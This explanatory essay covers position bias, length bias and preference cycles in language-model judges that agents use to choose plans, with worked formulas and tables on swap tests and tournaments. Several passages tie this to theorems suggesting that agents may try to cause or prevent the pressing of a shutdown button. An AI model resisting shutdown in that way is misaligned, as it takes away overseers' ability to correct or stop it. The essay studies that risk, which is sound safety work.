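# Position bias and preference cycles in language-model judges, and whether agents that choose plans by tournament are utility maximizers

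## Language-model judges in agents and the axioms of preference

A language-model judge is a language model that receives two options and names the better one. Developers first used judges to grade chatbots. Some now build them into agents that draft several plans, have a judge compare the plans two at a time, and carry out the winner. Judges are not fully consistent. A judge's answer can change when the two options swap places, and it can favor the longer text. A set of answers can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

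In decision theory, an agent whose preferences obey a few axioms behaves as though it were maximizing a single quantity, its utility. An agent that picks plans through an inconsistent judge might still be a noisy maximizer, which has one utility for each option but makes random errors when choosing, or it might violate the axioms outright. The difference matters for a group of theorems about when an agent will let people switch it off.

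In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" and made the first systematic study of the practice. They had tried the idea in an earlier blog post, and other groups were trying it at about the same time. They wanted a cheap substitute for the people who rate chatbots. In the pairwise version, the judge read a question and two answers, then picked the better answer or declared a tie. GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. They also described position bias, a tendency to favour the option in a certain position, and verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer answers more than their quality warrants. A bad verdict in that setting slightly changed a chatbot's score, whereas a bad verdict inside an agent can lead it to take the wrong action.

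### One run, from prompt to action

For example, an engineer asks an agent that looks after a company's computer systems to move the customer database to a new server this weekend. The request goes to the scaffold, the program around the language model. The scaffold generates options, calls the judge and acts on the result. It sends the request to the model three times and gets three draft plans. Plan A closes the service on Saturday night and copies everything at once. Plan B runs the old and new databases side by side and switches over when they match. Plan C moves customers across one region at a time.

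The scaffold then writes a second kind of prompt, containing the request, plan A, plan B and the question of which plan is better. The model that answers is the judge, and the plan it picks is the verdict. Next the scaffold runs a swap test, in which it sends the same prompt with plan B first. Suppose the judge picks B both times. The scaffold then has the judge compare B with plan C, again in both orders, and B wins both times. The scaffold adds plan B to the text that the agent works from, the model writes the first command, and the scaffold runs it on the company's servers. The choice took four judge calls, and the engineer may never see plans A and C.

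*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) describes a scaffold much like this one for solutions to mathematics, science and chess problems. It samples eight candidates and puts them through a knockout tournament. A tournament here is any rule that picks a winner or a ranking from pairwise verdicts. Guan and Du argue for comparing solutions rather than scoring them because two solutions may each look plausible alone, while an error stands out when the judge reads them side by side. The judge may also answer that it has no preference. If its verdict changes with the order in which it reads the two candidates, the scaffold chooses between them at random, and the winning answer doesn't show that this happened.

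Other scaffolds make a selection at every step. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested such an agent on computer-terminal tasks. One model proposes four or eight actions at each turn, and a stronger model picks the one to execute. In small trials they found pairwise tournaments too expensive, so they showed the stronger model the whole list. The coding product Cursor also has a selection step, in which it picks a winner among agents that have worked in parallel on the same problem. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that ranks research hypotheses through simulated debates between pairs of them.

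A judge that compares the same two plans twice may give different verdicts. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a judge that gives plan B a 60% chance will still choose plan A in about four runs out of ten. Developers can turn off the random choice by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but small differences between runs remain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines these differences in the probabilities and finds that they are negligible near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, the range where close calls fall. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the plans can also change the verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, treats random variation, position bias and sensitivity to wording as separate layers of unreliability. The distinction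 matters in practice because a majority vote over many calls reduces random variation but leaves a bias toward the first position unchanged if plan A always comes first.

### Four ways to stand toward two plans

We need a definition of preference to ask whether such an agent has consistent preferences. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from weak preference and defines the other preference relations in terms of it. An agent weakly prefers plan A to plan B if it ranks A at least as high as B. There are four possible cases, because the agent may or may not weakly prefer A to B, and may or may not weakly prefer B to A.

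| | Weakly prefers B to A | Does not weakly prefer B to A |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakly prefers A to B** | Indifference | Strict preference for A |
| **Does not weakly prefer A to B** | Strict preference for B | Preferential gap |

An agent strictly prefers the side-by-side switch to the Saturday closure if it ranks the switch higher, and is indifferent if it ranks the two exactly level. It has a preferential gap if it ranks neither plan at least as high as the other, for example because it has no rate of exchange between a night of lost service and a week of doubled server bills. In a single choice, a gap looks just like indifference, because the agent has to do something either way. A small improvement to one plan can distinguish them. Cutting ten minutes from the Saturday closure is enough to make an indifferent agent prefer that plan, but it may not change the ranking of an agent with a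 gap.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it weakly prefers at least one to the other. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of the Saturday closure and the region-by-region move to the other or is indifferent between them.

Transitivity requires that if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. For example, if it ranks the side-by-side switch at least as high as the Saturday closure, and the closure at least as high as the regional move, it must rank the switch at least as high as the regional move.

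Option-set independence means the preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available. If the agent prefers plan B to plan A when those are the only drafts, it still prefers B to A after plan C is added.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Plans seldom have certain results. Plan B might bring a 95% chance of a clean move, a 4% chance of an hour's outage and a 1% chance of lost records. Decision theorists call such a list of outcomes with their probabilities a lottery. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences over lotteries amount to maximizing a utility. The theorem needs four axioms, the same four against which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates language models:

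1. Completeness, as above.
2. Transitivity, as above.
3. Independence. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then for any third lottery Z and any probability p between 0 and 1, it strictly prefers the mixture pX + (1 − p)Z to the mixture pY + (1 − p)Z. For example, if plan B ranks above plan A, it still does when both plans face the same 10% risk that a power cut stops the work.
4. Continuity. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z ranks above Y and some other mixture of X and Z ranks below it. Let X be a clean move, Y an hour's outage and Z the loss of all records. A small enough risk of Z is worth running to get X instead of Y, and a large enough risk is not.

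An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L has at least as high an expected utility. For a lottery with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The preferences determine u except for its zero point and its unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) covers this uniqueness result in its machine-checked treatment of the theorem.

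The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything. The scaffold in the database example contains only prompts and a bracket, with no utility function, but its choices may or may not match those of a utility maximizer. The theorem does assume a single preference relation that stays the same whatever options are available. This assumption, option-set independence, is made before any axiom is stated, and it differs from the independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries. The theorem also does not cover judges whose answers vary between calls. If a judge names plan B in seven calls out of ten, someone has to decide what preference, if any, that frequency expresses.

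### One call, many calls, the whole agent

Whether a judge satisfies the axioms depends on what counts as its preference. The narrowest candidate is the verdict from a single call, on one pair shown in one order. One such verdict cannot violate transitivity, because a violation requires verdicts on three pairs. Completeness is nearly automatic if the prompt permits only "A" or "B". Guan and Du also allow the answer "no preference", which lets the judge decline to choose but does not show whether it is indifferent or has a preferential gap, meaning that it does not rank the two options even as equal.

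*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examines the probabilities of the possible answers behind a model's verdict. Its completeness index is the probability that the model chooses an option from the intended menu. A model that always chooses a listed option gets a perfect score, even if slightly improving either option would not change its choice. A high score is therefore no evidence against preferential gaps in Thornley's sense.

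A judge's preferences can also be defined by its choices over many calls, such as a hundred comparisons of plans A and B, half in each order. A natural rule is that the judge weakly prefers B to A if it names B at least half the time. If every call must name a plan, at least one of the two will always reach half, so this rule makes completeness true by definition. It does not guarantee transitivity, which has to be tested. The judge might name B over A in 70% of calls, A over C in 60%, and C over B in 55%, and more calls would not remove that cycle.

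*Utility Engineering* (2025) examines models' preferences over many comparisons and finds that larger models are more decisive, have fewer preference cycles and fit a utility function more closely. It uses decisiveness across different framings as a proxy for completeness. The proxy is imperfect because an agent that is indifferent between many options has complete preferences but would look indecisive.

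The widest place is the whole scaffold, from the engineer's request to the command on the server. Its behaviour also depends on which plans the model happens to draft, how the scaffold settles conflicting verdicts, and who meets whom in the bracket. Bhandari and colleagues write the probability that their agent takes action a in situation s as

π(a | s) = E[Select(a | s, L)],

where L is the random list of candidates, Select is the probability that the second model picks a from that list, and E averages over the lists that might have come up. They add that the pick may depend on the entire list. That is an allowance in their mathematics, and they did not measure how often it happens, but it leaves room for a failure of option-set independence.

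A pairwise tournament can fail the same condition even though its judge never sees more than two plans at a time. Suppose the judge always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, whichever plan is shown first. The scaffold matches A with B first. A wins, then loses to C, and the agent carries out C. If the model had drafted only B and C, the agent would have carried out B. The judge's verdicts violate transitivity, so the agent's choice between B and C depends on whether A is also an option. Someone who saw only runs with all three plans and the same bracket would not detect the violation, because the agent would choose C every time.

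Inconsistencies in individual verdicts can also disappear when the verdicts are aggregated. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare chatbots' answers and found cycles on some individual instructions. When they averaged over all instructions and both answer orders, no cycles remained among the twenty chatbots. A few returned when they called the judge only once per comparison, with the answers in random order. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed some of its verdicts, but the same chatbots filled its top places in all ten runs. Two Claude Sonnet judges were less consistent and reshuffled even their top three or top five in about half of the paired runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) similarly reports that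 changing the judge's setup altered many individual verdicts but left the overall score almost unchanged.

Leaderboards average over hundreds of prompts, but an agent choosing how to move a database has only three plans to compare, a few judge calls and one action to take. A stable leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that any particular choice by an agent was stable.

Thornley's theorems suggest that agents with a shutdown button will often try to cause or prevent its being pressed if they meet certain conditions, including option-set independence, transitivity and, in two of the three theorems, completeness. Designers can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the conditions, and Thornley is exploring agents that violate completeness. The conditions apply to whatever system acts, which in the database example is the whole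 scaffold. A cycle in the judge's verdicts therefore takes the agent outside the theorems only if the agent's behavior still violates at least one condition.

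## How the order of two options changes the verdict

Position bias is the easiest of a judge's inconsistencies to measure, because a scaffold can swap two plans without changing their wording. But a changed verdict doesn't prove bias, since a judge may also give different answers to the same prompt. Measuring the bias requires many swap tests and a model of how an unbiased judge would respond.

### The swap test

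Suppose the judge compares plans A and B from the database example once in each order and has to pick one each time. If it picks the same plan both times, it is consistent on that pair. If it picks different plans, it has chosen either the first-listed plan both times or the second-listed plan both times. A judge that may also declare a tie can pick a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other.

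*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) summarizes swap tests with two numbers. The first is consistency, the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same after the swap, and the second is the share of inconsistent pairs on which the judge picked whichever option came first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses a single number, which measures how far the share of verdicts for the first position is from one half. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038 and the small model Qwen 3 8B 0.192. A low score means only that a judge has no overall lean toward either position. A judge that always picked the first plan on half of the pairs and the last plan on the other half would score zero but fail every swap test.

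### A model with a position term

The usual way to separate order from preference is to give each option a utility and add a term for position. Let Δ be the judge's utility for option i minus its utility for option j, and let b be the position term. Then

P(judge picks i, with i first) = σ(Δ + b)

P(judge picks i, with i last) = σ(Δ − b)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. A positive b favors the first position and a negative b the last. The utilities here come from how often the judge picks each option, not from choices between lotteries. Without b, this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into ratings.

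For example, let i be the better plan, with Δ = 1, and let b = −2.35, a strong bias toward the last position. The judge picks i with probability σ(−1.35), about 0.21, when i comes first, and σ(3.35), about 0.97, when i comes last. The average is 0.59. A judge with the same utilities and no position term would pick i with probability 0.73 in either order. If the two calls of a swap test are independent, the chance of each pair of verdicts is the product of the probabilities of the two verdicts.

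| Outcome of the swap test | No position term | Position term −2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better plan both times | 53.4% | 19.9% |
| Picks the worse plan both times | 7.2% | 2.7% |
| Picks the first plan both times | 19.7% | 0.7% |
| Picks the last plan both times | 19.7% | 76.7% |

The unbiased judge fails 39% of its swap tests through random variation alone. Its failures favor the first and last options equally, while nearly all of the biased judge's failures favor the last. The failure rate therefore overstates position bias, and the direction of the failures is better evidence of it. Random variation also lowers accuracy figures that require the right verdict in both orders. The unbiased judge is right 73% of the time in one call, but only 53% of the time in both of two calls.

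Averaging over both orders never reverses a preference in this model. The average is above one half when σ(Δ + b) is greater than 1 − σ(Δ − b), which equals σ(b − Δ). Because σ is increasing, this happens exactly when Δ is positive. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves this and also shows that averaging multiplies the margin, or distance from one half, by (1 − t²)/(1 − t²v²), where t = tanh(b/2) and v = tanh(Δ/2). In the example the factor is 0.37, so the margin falls from 0.23 to 0.09.

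With a smaller margin, the scaffold has to make more calls. A majority vote over 11 calls is enough for the unbiased judge to pick the better plan 95% of the time. The biased judge reaches 96% with 40 calls, half in each order. If the better plan comes first in all 40 calls, the majority picks the worse plan more than 99.9% of the time, because every call repeats the same bias.

Voting works here only because the verdicts are random. At temperature zero, a judge almost always gives the more probable answer. In the example, that is always the plan shown last, so the votes split evenly however many calls the scaffold makes. The scaffold could still recover the preference by averaging the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts, but not every provider reveals them.

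At temperature zero, the model also predicts that a verdict will flip when the position term is larger than the utility gap, so flips should be concentrated among close pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* confirms this for six small judges that compared two texts and chose the one students would find easier. When Ayyagari swapped the order of answers from two models of clearly different quality, the same model won overall in all ten reruns, in either position. Ayyagari warns that a wide quality gap could hide a bias that would show on near ties. An agent often compares several drafts by the same model for the same request, so close pairs may be common.

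### Three judges on news summaries

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated position terms for three inexpensive models. The models judged 1,000 pairs of summaries sampled from SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles summarized by 16 systems. Each model read every pair in both orders at temperature zero and replied with a single letter for one summary, the other or a tie.

| Judge | Estimated β | Pairs with a changed verdict | Always first | Always last | Other changes |
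|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −2.35 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The other changes fit neither pattern, as when the judge names a winner in one order and a tie in the other. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many pairs these counts are drawn from, but only the full sample of 1,000 is large enough to include Claude-Haiku-4.5's 908 changed verdicts. On that basis, the model changed its verdict on about 91% of pairs and picked whichever summary came last both times on 79%.

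Their β is half of the b in the formulas above. They give one option the weight θ + β and the other −θ − β, so the log-odds (the logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's) are 2θ + 2β in one order and 2θ − 2β in the other. Claude-Haiku-4.5's estimate of −2.35 therefore corresponds to b = −4.7, twice the bias in the worked example. With Δ = 1, a judge with this bias would pick the better option with probability 0.02 when it comes first and 0.997 when it comes last. The average is 0.51, which is still above one half, but a majority vote would need more than 300 calls to find the better option 95% of the time. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is compatible with no bias.

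Other measurements of the same models give different results. *Reliability without Validity* gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a lean of only 0.041 on its scale, whereas the counts from Zhang and colleagues imply a lean of about 0.4. Cai and colleagues found Claude Haiku 4.5 among the five most order-sensitive of 21 judges on questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For GPT-4o-mini, even the direction of the lean varies. Yagubyan found that the first answer won most calls on 21 of 29 questions, whereas on SummEval the model leaned toward the last summary. Yagubyan's sample is small, but the contrast suggests that position bias depends on the prompt and the task as well as the model. Requiring a bare letter without prior reasoning may have contributed to the extreme result for Claude Haiku 4.5. A developer therefore has to measure the position term on the kind of plans the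 agent will compare, rather than take it from a published table.

### Separating order from preference

If option i always comes first, the data reveal only the sum Δ + b. No number of calls can then distinguish a preference for i from a preference for the first position. Cai and colleagues worked out which sets of comparisons can separate them. One pair in both orders is enough, provided that comparisons link all the options. A loop of single-order comparisons can also work. Suppose A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. Adding the three log-odds gives

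(u_A − u_B + b) + (u_B − u_C + b) + (u_C − u_A + b) = 3b.

The utilities cancel, leaving the position term. In the same loop, a strong preference for the first position can produce a cycle even though the judge has one utility for each option.

Cai and colleagues built a method called DIAL on this result. It fits one utility per option and one position term per judge, then ranks the options by utility. Its first stage needs no human labels. A later stage uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the utilities toward human preferences, since a judge without position bias may still choose different options than people would.

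They fit the position term explicitly because averaged verdicts don't behave like verdicts from an unbiased judge. Suppose A has a gap of 1 over B, and B a gap of 1 over C, with b = −2.35. Averaged over both orders, the judge picks A over B with probability 0.59, and B over C with the same probability. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those two figures predicts 0.67 for A over C, but the true average is 0.70. The averaged verdicts still rank the three options correctly, so the distortion matters more to someone who wants to know how strong a preference is than to an agent that only needs a winner.

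Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, 18 of them open-weight models, with every comparison in both orders. The position terms varied in size and sign and broadly tracked how often each judge failed the swap test. When the researchers discarded 95% of the verdicts from one of the two orders, methods that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL stayed stable. It also stayed stable when they added eight simulated judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content.

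The options in these experiments were chatbots, each with many answers to compare. An agent's plans are new in every run, and a few calls aren't enough to determine both their utilities and the judge's position term, b. A scaffold could estimate b in advance from other pairs and correct for it, but this assumes that b is much the same for every pair. In a simulation, Cai and colleagues let b vary from pair to pair. DIAL's error in estimating each judge's average b rose from 0.039 to 0.114, and its rankings became somewhat less accurate but remained better than those of methods that ignored order. They did not test whether one correction per judge would give the right verdict on a single new pair.

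### Newer models, code and long runs

The strongest current judges still change some of their verdicts when the order of the two options is reversed. In *CodeHOI* (2026), two Claude and two GPT judges compared animated scenes of hands and objects that code-writing agents had produced for 20 tasks. Reversing the order changed between 11.7% and 20.0% of each judge's preferences, with Claude Opus 5.5 changing the most. In *mimeo* (2026), a study of skills that agents acquire from experts' public writing, Claude Opus 5 kept its verdict on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question, and GPT-5.6-terra-pro on 54% to 79%. These judges could call ties, so random verdicts wouldn't be expected to match 50% of the time. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers containing advertisements. They changed 31% of their verdicts on average, and the most consistent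 judge changed 24%. All these figures include random variation as well as position bias.

Tasks with a known right answer show how much order reduces judges' accuracy. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), judges had to tell a correct formal proof from an incorrect one.

| Judge | Right when the correct proof is first | Right when the correct proof is second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% |
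| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% |

If we treat each row as one typical pair, the additive formula gives Claude Opus 4.5 a position term of about 0.45 and a utility gap of about 1.3 in favor of the correct proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B has a position term of about 2.6 and a gap of only 0.35, so almost all of its apparent skill in the first column comes from its preference for the first position. GPT-4o tends to favor the second option, as does the small Qwen judge in *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which was more accurate on software-engineering tasks when the right answer came second.

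In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), requiring the right verdict in both orders lowered accuracy by 8% to 24% for general-purpose models and by 10% to 45% for models specially trained as judges. Some of that loss would occur without any position bias, as the worked example showed, but order still affected the specially trained judges.

*AgentLens* (2026) tests whether a judge comparing long records of coding agents at work loses track of the record it read first. The judge gives a score s(A,B) with agent A first and s(B,A) with agent B first, where a positive score favors the agent in first place. The stable preference for A is (s(A,B) − s(B,A))/2, and the effect of order is (s(A,B) + s(B,A))/2. When the judge compared agents running Claude Opus and the weaker Claude Haiku, all five of its measures favored the same agent in both orders. These results are averages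 over many tasks between agents of very different quality, so they are weak evidence about a single choice between two similar plans.

### Order inside a scoring rubric

Even when a judge scores each plan separately, the order of the text in its prompt can affect the score. The prompt usually contains a rubric that lists the possible scores with a description of each. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) shuffled these descriptions for six open-weight judges on four datasets and found that their order matters. If a rubric has five descriptions and each score appears equally often in each position, an unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position more often, at 28%, compared with 17% for the last.

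When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria also changed the scores. The change was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests and reached 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

These shifts can change which option wins. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four candidate answers per prompt, first by scores from the standard rubric order and then by scores averaged over balanced orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall lean, changed its top answer on at least 21% of prompts. Ties may account for some of these changes, since a judge that gives whole-number scores at temperature zero will often score candidates equally.

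The same experiments tested ways to reduce the bias. Averaging the judge's scores over ten balanced orders brought them closer to human ratings. Ten readings in one fixed order achieved only 8% of that gain, while three different orders achieved 70% and five achieved 87%. Random orders did about as well as exact balancing. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the descriptions had almost no effect. Two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Raising the temperature left it unchanged, and more reasoning effort didn't reliably remove it.

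### What a scaffold can do about order

A scaffold that uses pairwise verdicts can randomize the order of the options, combine the verdicts from both orders, or declare a tie when the two verdicts differ. The table shows the result of each rule for the worked example, where the utility gap is 1 and the position term is −2.35.

| Rule | Calls | Better plan wins | Worse plan wins | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
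| Better plan always first | 1 | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| Random order | 1 | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 2 | 20% | 3% | 77% |
| Both orders, coin toss after disagreement | 2 | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Majority of 40 calls, half in each order | 40 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

Randomizing the order of the two plans keeps position bias from consistently favoring either one, and it requires no extra calls to the judge. In any single run, though, a plan's position can still decide the result.

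Evaluations commonly count disagreement between the two orders as a tie. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 judges each pair in both orders, and an answer wins only if both verdicts favor it. This rule makes the remaining verdicts more reliable. Under the additive model, the odds that two agreeing verdicts favor the better plan are e^(2Δ) to 1, which doesn't depend on b. In the example, agreeing verdicts are right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for one call to an unbiased judge.

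However, this rule produces many ties. *WARP* (2026) applies it to five judges, and 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons ended without a winner. A tie may come from position bias, random variation or two options that really are close, so it doesn't establish that the judge has no preference.

An evaluator can record a tie and move on, but an agent has to do something. If the scaffold tosses a coin after each disagreement, as Guan and Du's does, the better plan wins exactly as often as it would in one call with a random order. To see why, let p and q be the chances that the judge picks the better plan in the two orders. The plan wins outright with probability pq and wins half of the disagreements, so its total is

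pq + ½[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] = ½(p + q).

The second call therefore improves the choice only if the scaffold responds to the disagreement with something other than a coin toss. It could make more calls on that pair, have a different judge decide, or show both plans to the engineer. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) suggests a way to avoid some of the second calls. It applied simple classifiers to the internal activations of four judges as they compared a pair in one order. The classifiers predicted whether the verdict would flip in the other order better than the other available signals did. If its developer has access to the judge's activations, a scaffold could then repeat only the comparisons at risk of flipping.

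## When a preference for longer answers is consistent and when it is not

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of two plans can cancel its position bias but not its verbosity bias, because the longer plan is longer in either order. A judge with verbosity bias still ranks plans consistently, though often wrongly, if it credits every plan for its own length. But if it considers length only when two plans seem about equally good, its preferences can form a cycle.

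### Separating length from quality

A preference for longer answers isn't always a bias. A migration plan that explains how to restore the old database if the copy fails is longer than a plan without that step, and better. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two ways to isolate the bias. Researchers can lengthen an answer without adding information and have the judge compare the two versions, or they can check whether the judge tends to favor longer answers across a large set of ordinary comparisons. However, rewriting can change an answer's fluency and style along with its length, and ordinary answers of different lengths may also differ in quality.

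Repeating sentences is the crudest way to pad an answer. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) added repeated sentences to good answers, making the padded versions worse by construction. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, picked the padded version in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones, but each figure comes from only 40 verdicts.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used subtler padding. A language model expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, adding elaboration but no new facts. The judges could declare a tie, which was the expected verdict. Soumik's score is the share of pairs on which a judge picks the longer answer minus the share on which it picks the shorter one, so zero means no overall preference for either length. Three of the five judges favored the padded answers. A second set of 25 pairs matched a full answer against the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All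 five judges picked the full answer at least 88% of the time, so they did recognize when extra length added substance.

If the right answers are known, a judge's preference for longer answers can be measured without rewriting any of them. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is right. A positive difference indicates that the judge favors longer answers, although the two groups of pairs may also differ in other ways.

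The best-known statistical correction dates from 2024. AlpacaEval is a test in which a judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a baseline model, and developers could raise a chatbot's win rate just by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a win rate that corrects for this. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the chatbot, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

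P(judge picks the chatbot's answer) = σ(m + d + λ·Δℓ),

where m stands for the chatbot, d for the instruction, Δℓ for the length difference and λ for the weight on length. Setting Δℓ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

Such a correction can also remove credit that a longer answer deserves. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness that don't depend on length, and information mass, which depends on length. They control for length by comparing answers of similar length instead of subtracting an estimated effect.

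### Current judges, code and agent transcripts

*Reliability without Validity* measured the correlation between the length difference and the verdict on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human ratings. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including Soumik's five. The two methods gave very different results.

| Judge | Lean toward padded answers | Correlation with length on MT-Bench |
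|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The materials probably explain much of the gap. MT-Bench pairs answers from different chatbots, which often differ in substance, whereas Soumik's pairs have nearly the same content. The prompts also differed, and *Reliability without Validity* used only one, with built-in reasoning switched off. An agent that compares several drafts by one model is closer to Soumik's setup, so a low correlation on MT-Bench offers little reassurance about that agent. However, Soumik's sample is small, and Claude Sonnet 4's lean toward shorter answers amounts to a net six pairs out of 50.

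Extra length can make a judge harsher or more lenient toward a program. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, inserted functions that the program never called and asked judges whether the program was correct. On Python, GPT-4o became harsher. It accepted 78% of correct programs instead of 85%, and rejected slightly more of the incorrect ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient, rejecting 57% of incorrect programs instead of 64%. These judges, all older models, assessed one program at a time.

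Agent transcripts, the records of an agent's reasoning and tool calls, show a similar mixture. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between two transcripts of the same task. When the task needed no tools, judges often preferred a transcript with unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly. Wang and colleagues call this "effort bias", but they identified it by reading the errors and don't report how often it occurred.

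*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which three judges instead recognized success less often in longer web-agent transcripts. They recognized 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of transcripts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Longer transcripts may come from harder tasks, so length alone may not be the cause.

Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and several judges did worse than chance. The input includes both transcripts, so apart from any bonus for length, a transcript's chances may depend on its opponent's length as well as its own.

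### A bonus for length gives a consistent ranking

Suppose a judge sees a quality q in each plan and adds a bonus of λ for every unit of its length ℓ. It picks the plan with the higher total,

v = q + λℓ.

A plan's total score, including its length bonus, is the same whichever plan it is compared with. Ranking plans by this score is complete and transitive because the scores are numbers. The bonus doesn't have to grow steadily with length. A judge that favors plans of about 300 words and marks down anything shorter or longer is just as consistent, because its bonus still depends only on the plan being scored.

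For example, let three drafts have these qualities and lengths:

| Plan | Quality | Length | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 7 |

The judge ranks the plans from best to worst when the bonus is small and from worst to best when it is large. No value of λ produces a cycle. The biased judge maximizes a utility function, but not the one its developer wanted.

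The same holds if the verdicts vary at random around these totals, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The judge is then a noisy maximizer with utility v. If the length bonus outweighs a gap in quality, taking a majority vote over more calls makes the judge more likely to choose the worse plan. For example, a plan that is worse by 1 on the log-odds scale but earns a length bonus of 2 wins a majority vote over 11 calls about 95% of the time.

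An agent with such a judge may well do what its engineer doesn't want, but the length bonus is no reason to think the agent violates completeness or transitivity. So the bonus doesn't prevent Thornley's theorems from applying to the agent.

### A threshold for quality can produce a cycle

Now suppose the plans are the same, but the judge picks the better of two plans if they differ in quality by two or more, and otherwise picks the longer one.

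| Comparison | Difference in quality | What decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | Length | B |
| B and C | 1 | Length | C |
| A and C | 2 | Quality | A |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. No set of totals can reproduce these verdicts, because the first two require C's total to exceed A's and the third requires the reverse. The judge names a winner for every pair, so only transitivity fails. It also passes every swap test and returns the same cycle every time.

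Each verdict is sensible by itself, because a judge that can't measure quality precisely has some reason to ignore small differences and look at something else. But the judge ignores them one pair at a time, and two negligible losses in quality add up to one that it notices, which creates the cycle. If the judge used length only to break exact ties in quality, there would be no cycle.

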